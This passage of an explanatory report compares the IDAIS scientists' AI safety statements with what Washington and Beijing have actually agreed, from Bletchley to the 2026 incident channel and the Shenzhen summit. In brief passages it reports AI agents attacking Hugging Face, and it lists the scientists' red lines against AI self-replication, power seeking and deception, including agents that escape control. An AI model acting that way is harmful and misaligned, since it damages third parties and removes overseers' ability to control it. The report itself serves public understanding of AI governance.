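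In Shanghai the officials were more visible. On 24 July 2025, the third day of the IDAIS meeting, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other experts. Chen sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of 24 top officials. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) includes a photograph of Chen and Hinton and describes the guests as attending the World AI Conference (WAIC), which opened two days later. Yao was also at the reception, according to Concordia AI, and Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology during the conference. The official accounts of these conversations mention safety in general terms without specifying which risks were discussed. Within a few days, Hinton had signed a joint statement on AI safety and discussed AI safety with the Chinese government, so a slightly careless account could merge the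 two events.

### Statements released beside official summits

IDAIS meetings often take place shortly before official events, when ministers and journalists are paying attention to AI. This timing makes sense for people who want to influence governments, but it also means their statements appear in the news the same week as the governments' texts.

The clearest factual error in the coverage is in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which says the first dialogue took place at Bletchley Park. It took place at Ditchley Park, as the ITU report correctly says. The two country houses have similar names, and the governments' summit opened at Bletchley the day after the Oxford statement came out. A reader who looks up Bletchley will find a declaration on the dangers of AI that the United States and China did sign. Gardels edits the magazine Noema and co-founded the Berggruen Institute,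 which publishes it and co-hosted the Venice meeting, so even people close to the dialogues can mix up the two events. The article does credit the statement to "leading scientists from both East and West".

It also compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. The conferences grew out of a manifesto calling for people to come together "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed". Gardels credits Pugwash with influence on several arms-control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The comparison is reasonable, but it can lead readers to confuse scientists who argue for a treaty with states that conclude one.

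Noema may have accidentally introduced another confusion. It presents the Venice recommendations "in full", but in its version the research funds should grow to a third of AI research and development, rather than to "a significant fraction" as in AGORA's copy. The definition of a safety case also differs. Noema probably printed an earlier draft.

Background paragraphs can also lead a hurried reader to think that scientists and governments signed the same agreement, even when every sentence is correct. Right after discussing the Beijing meeting, the Financial Times mentioned that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI, and that 28 nations had made commitments at Bletchley. Pandaily mentioned the Shanghai scientists directly after an official plan for AI governance and a message from the UN secretary-general. It concluded that "these moves" showed "policymakers and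 scientists" starting to coordinate.

### Three Shanghai documents

The official plan that Pandaily mentioned is one of three texts from Shanghai with confusingly similar names.

| Document | Date | Who issued it |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance | July 2024 | Shanghai's party secretary announced it at the World AI Conference |
| Shanghai Consensus | 25 July 2025 | Scientists and other experts at the fourth IDAIS meeting |
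| Global AI Governance Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | The World AI Conference, on the day of Premier Li Qiang's opening speech |

The 2024 Declaration came out a year before the scientists met in the city. Concordia AI (2024) reports that Chen Jining announced it at the conference's opening ceremony, where Li Qiang also spoke. The Declaration is an official Chinese text, and IDAIS had no part in announcing it.

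The two texts from 2025 are easier to mix up because they were released on consecutive days. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that Yao and other scientists released the Consensus on the evening of 25 July. The next morning Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the conference released the Action Plan.

The contents differ a good deal. The scientists wrote about AI systems that deceive people and escape control, and they asked for red lines. The Action Plan has 13 sections, most of them on innovation, infrastructure, data, energy and help for developing countries, with the United Nations as the main forum. Its safety section covers risk assessment, sharing information about threats and emergency response, but it sets no red lines. The wording is less useful for telling them apart, because the Action Plan opens with "we propose", as the Beijing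 scientists did, and calls on "all parties" to act.

Even the Action Plan's official standing is somewhat unclear. Concordia AI points out that it was published in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. It was not a joint plan with the United States. The White House published its own AI action plan the same week, and its theme was American leadership.

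### Checking a headline

Suppose a headline reads "China and US agree red lines for AI". Four questions will usually settle what happened:

1. Who signed? Look for the list of signatures in the text itself. A list of people with their universities and companies points to a scientists' statement. In an agreement between governments, countries endorse the text or officials sign for them, as Wang Yi did for China with the 2026 treaty on the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai government's website.
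2. Did both governments take part? A Chinese official in the audience, or a Chinese plan released the same week, says nothing about Washington.
3. Have both governments confirmed it? The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry would normally each announce an agreement between them, even if their accounts differed.
4. Did they mean it to be legally binding? This is worth asking only if governments agreed to the text in the first place.

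If the headline referred to the 2024 Beijing statement, the list of signatures alone would show that it was wrong. The Bletchley Declaration would take longer to check. Both governments endorsed it, so "agree" would be fair, but the declaration isn't a treaty and sets no red lines.

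## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what the scientists contributed

The official record begins with the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, which the United States and China endorsed along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The governments recognised that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and meet again, but left each country to choose its own policies. Washington and Beijing have since taken several bilateral steps, none of them a treaty.

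### From Bletchley to Lima

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* summarises what each government published afterwards. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project or rule. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations at the centre of global governance, which the Americans did not endorse.

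The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's team at the meeting, with the technical agencies in support. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included officials who specialised in AI safety. Geopolitechs infers from this choice of delegates that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, while Washington saw them as a channel for managing particular risks.

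In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most specific commitment related to AI that both governments clearly accept. It has no legal force and provides for no inspections. It also allows a president to order a strike because an AI system has reported incoming missiles, even with only minutes to check the report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to work out more detailed controls, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China.

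The newsletter says the Geneva talks "produced" the nuclear statement. The talks may have helped, but the officials in Geneva announced no such statement, and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for its own nuclear weapons.

### The dialogue of 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one by then, according to Geopolitechs. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he answered "That could be. We talked about it", and added that they were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state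 actors.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York during tariff negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, wording that is consistent with the Geneva meeting two years earlier because it covers only those consultations. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent told reporters the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

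Xi was in the United States on a state visit later that week, and each government then published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has AI in seventh place, just ahead of two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the matching passage from the White House fact sheet. Both governments describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. There are three differences:

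- The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The American one has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents".
- The Chinese ministry wrote that the next exchange would take place "in November 2026", the White House "by November 2026".
- The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, while the ministry wrote that they "agree on the establishment" of it.

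The use of "superintelligence" in the American text is probably the least important difference between the two governments' accounts, though it looks like the biggest. Trump prefers the term to "artificial intelligence", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake, and wants all US documents to use it. The American text therefore probably covers ordinary chatbots and today's agents, even though in technical writing superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese ministry did not use it.

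Neither government defined what counts as an incident. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The September texts don't make clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar attack, how soon, or whom it should call. Bessent had spoken of threats to national security, but neither government's description of the channel includes that qualification.

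Sun told Lim and Kok that an alert system could become the first US–China mechanism made specifically for AI crises, and that it requires shared vulnerabilities more than trust. He said it would need named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Lim and Kok were less hopeful, because earlier direct lines between the two countries have been unreliable. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also doubted that the countries would use the system effectively, and pointed out that the proposal left out private companies. That is a serious gap because a company may well be the first to know that its agents have escaped.

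### The November meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel through the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no progress on the channel. Bessent also did not mention a session in the remarks Reuters reported the next day. The governments could say that the presidents' own conversation met the deadline, because they had promised only an "exchange". The Korea Times had guessed in September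 that the phrase referred to the Shenzhen summit.

Bessent did tell CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first rule is broader than the other two. A ship's defences that shoot down missiles automatically would break it but probably comply with the others.

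Xinhua's account is weaker. In it, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but Xinhua did not report that Trump had agreed or that the two had discussed military decisions. The account does include an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, so brevity alone is unlikely to explain why it doesn't mention one on military AI. For now, the agreement rests on one American official's description of a private meeting. More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

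### An accord, a pact and a framework

Three larger agreements reported in 2026 do not fit the official record: an AI "accord" reached in Geneva in January, a signed "pact" in May and a preliminary "framework" in June.

The January accord is the least plausible. Concordia AI wrote in May that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since the nuclear statement of 2024. It also reported that, at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for the official dialogue to be revived. He would have had little reason to do so if the two governments had just reached an accord. Somebody may have misdated the real Geneva talks and described them as an agreement.

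The May pact was based on a real decision, since the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI. But agreeing to talk comes before negotiating terms, and neither government announced a signed document on AI. Lim and Kok were more cautious than the ministry, writing that the leaders had discussed the dialogue in May without formalising it.

As for June, Asia Times reports that on 21 July Reuters still described the talks as planned, and called them the first official US–China dialogue on AI (presumably the first under Trump, given the Geneva meeting). Officials may have privately exchanged drafts before then, but that would not amount to a framework between the two governments. The Commerce Ministry's description of the September meeting as a first dialogue is also evidence against one.

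A new example appeared within hours of the Shenzhen summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) does not list the guardrails. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Bessent's quoted remarks, and BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. The headline is best treated as unconfirmed.

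### The commitments beside the Beijing red lines

The US and Chinese governments have accepted none of the five red lines in the scientists' Beijing statement, though anyone who mistook the statement for a US–China agreement would believe they had accepted them all.

| Beijing red line | Closest official step | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to stay under human control | Any agreed limit on systems that copy or improve themselves |
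| Power seeking | The same call | Any mention of AI systems gaining power or influence |
| Assisting weapon development | Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors | An agreed rule on what models may help people to design |
| Cyberattacks | The incident channel of September 2026 | A ban; the channel would carry news of an incident |
| Deception | Bessent's plan to share testing methods | Any agreed rule on systems that mislead their makers |

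The third row needs a qualification because both countries are parties to the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, which bind them whether or not anyone uses AI to make the weapons. But both countries joined long before the scientists wrote their list, and the conventions do not set rules for developers on what a chatbot may explain to a student.

The table has no row for the nuclear statement because nothing on the scientists' list corresponds to it. The Beijing signatories wanted to stop AI systems from helping people design weapons of mass destruction, while Biden and Xi were concerned with who decides to fire existing weapons. The military understanding that Bessent described has no counterpart on the list either. The governments have been specific on only a few points, all about how their own armed forces use AI. The scientists were mostly concerned with what developers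 build, and on that subject the governments have agreed only to talk.

### Did the scientists shape policy?

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four convenors of the first dialogue, has claimed that governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements. He is well placed to know, since the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but he also has an obvious interest in the statements being seen as influential. "Used" could mean that a ministry copied a passage into a regulation, which would leave evidence outsiders could find, or only that an official read a statement.

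The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) claims more generally that dialogues of this kind inform official talks. It gives no example, such as a sentence in an official text that a negotiator remembers taking from the scientists, so the claim is not evidence of influence.

Researchers wrote most of the documents that cite IDAIS. Two academic papers on US–China cooperation discuss it, as does the ITU, and the AGORA database includes two of its statements. China's list of the September outcomes does not mention the scientists, and neither does the White House passage on AI quoted in The Korea Times. These omissions are only weak evidence that the scientists had no influence, because diplomats rarely credit anyone in a communiqué.

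The order of events limits the influence the scientists could have had. The Oxford scientists published their statement the day before governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, probably too late to change a text that 28 countries had to approve. The Geneva talks came two months after the Beijing statement, but Biden and Xi had decided to hold them the previous November. The scientists could still have affected what officials discussed in Geneva, though the published summaries contain no evidence of it.

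The events of 2026 may be the best evidence that the scientists influenced the two governments. In April the London signatories warned that AI would soon give non-state actors some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and urged the United States and China to coordinate. A month later Bessent gave the same danger as the reason for talks. The incident channel also resembles the scientists' earlier request in Venice that national authorities report AI incidents to each other.

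Both have simpler explanations. In the interview where he announced the talks, Bessent pointed to the "step function jump" in capability of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and said he expected more such jumps from OpenAI and Google. Companies had briefed him on their own models, so he had little need for a scientists' statement to make him worry about who else might get hold of them. Incident channels are also a standard tool. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and Xiao Qian, who helps run a separate Track II dialogue with Brookings, recommended a channel for AI incidents the day before Trump's visit to Beijing began. Bessent said the Americans proposed the alert system, so if the idea came from a Chinese adviser, it would have had to reach Washington first.

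IDAIS is more likely to have influenced governments through its participants than through its documents. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed three IDAIS statements, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Officials listen to her, and she may well have passed on arguments from the scientists' meetings. But she also takes part in other dialogues and had her own views before IDAIS existed, so nobody can say how much of what she tells officials comes from IDAIS.

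Even if the scientists supplied the idea for a rule, neither government would be committed to anything until it accepted that rule. An official who heard the Beijing presentation might put the red line on self-replication into a briefing for He Lifeng, who might raise it with Bessent. The scientists would then have informed both governments, a real achievement for a private meeting, but either government could still drop the subject after one conversation.

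### The Pugwash precedent

Such influence can take years to show, and supporters of IDAIS often cite the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War, where some of the participating scientists were close to political leaders. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960 and became John F. Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

The talks on a nuclear test ban show that a scientists' proposal could reach a head of government without becoming part of a treaty. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors, and the Americans feared that without them they could not tell a secret underground test from an earthquake. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors with few inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy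 that December. The two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

Historians disagree about how much credit Pugwash deserves. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout also pushed the governments towards the 1963 treaty. The case for its influence is stronger with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists had spent years telling Soviet colleagues that such defences would speed up the arms race, while Soviet leaders still saw the defences as harmless. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who used Soviet sources and interviews for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that these contacts helped change minds in Moscow. He also finds that scientists' influence depended on the political system. Soviet scientists had trouble reaching the leadership, but a leader they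 persuaded could change policy quickly. American scientists got a hearing more easily but found it harder to change policy.

Evangelista could make that argument because archives had opened and participants had begun to talk, more than 25 years after the treaty. Comparable records on IDAIS, such as ministry briefings and negotiators' notes, are still closed.
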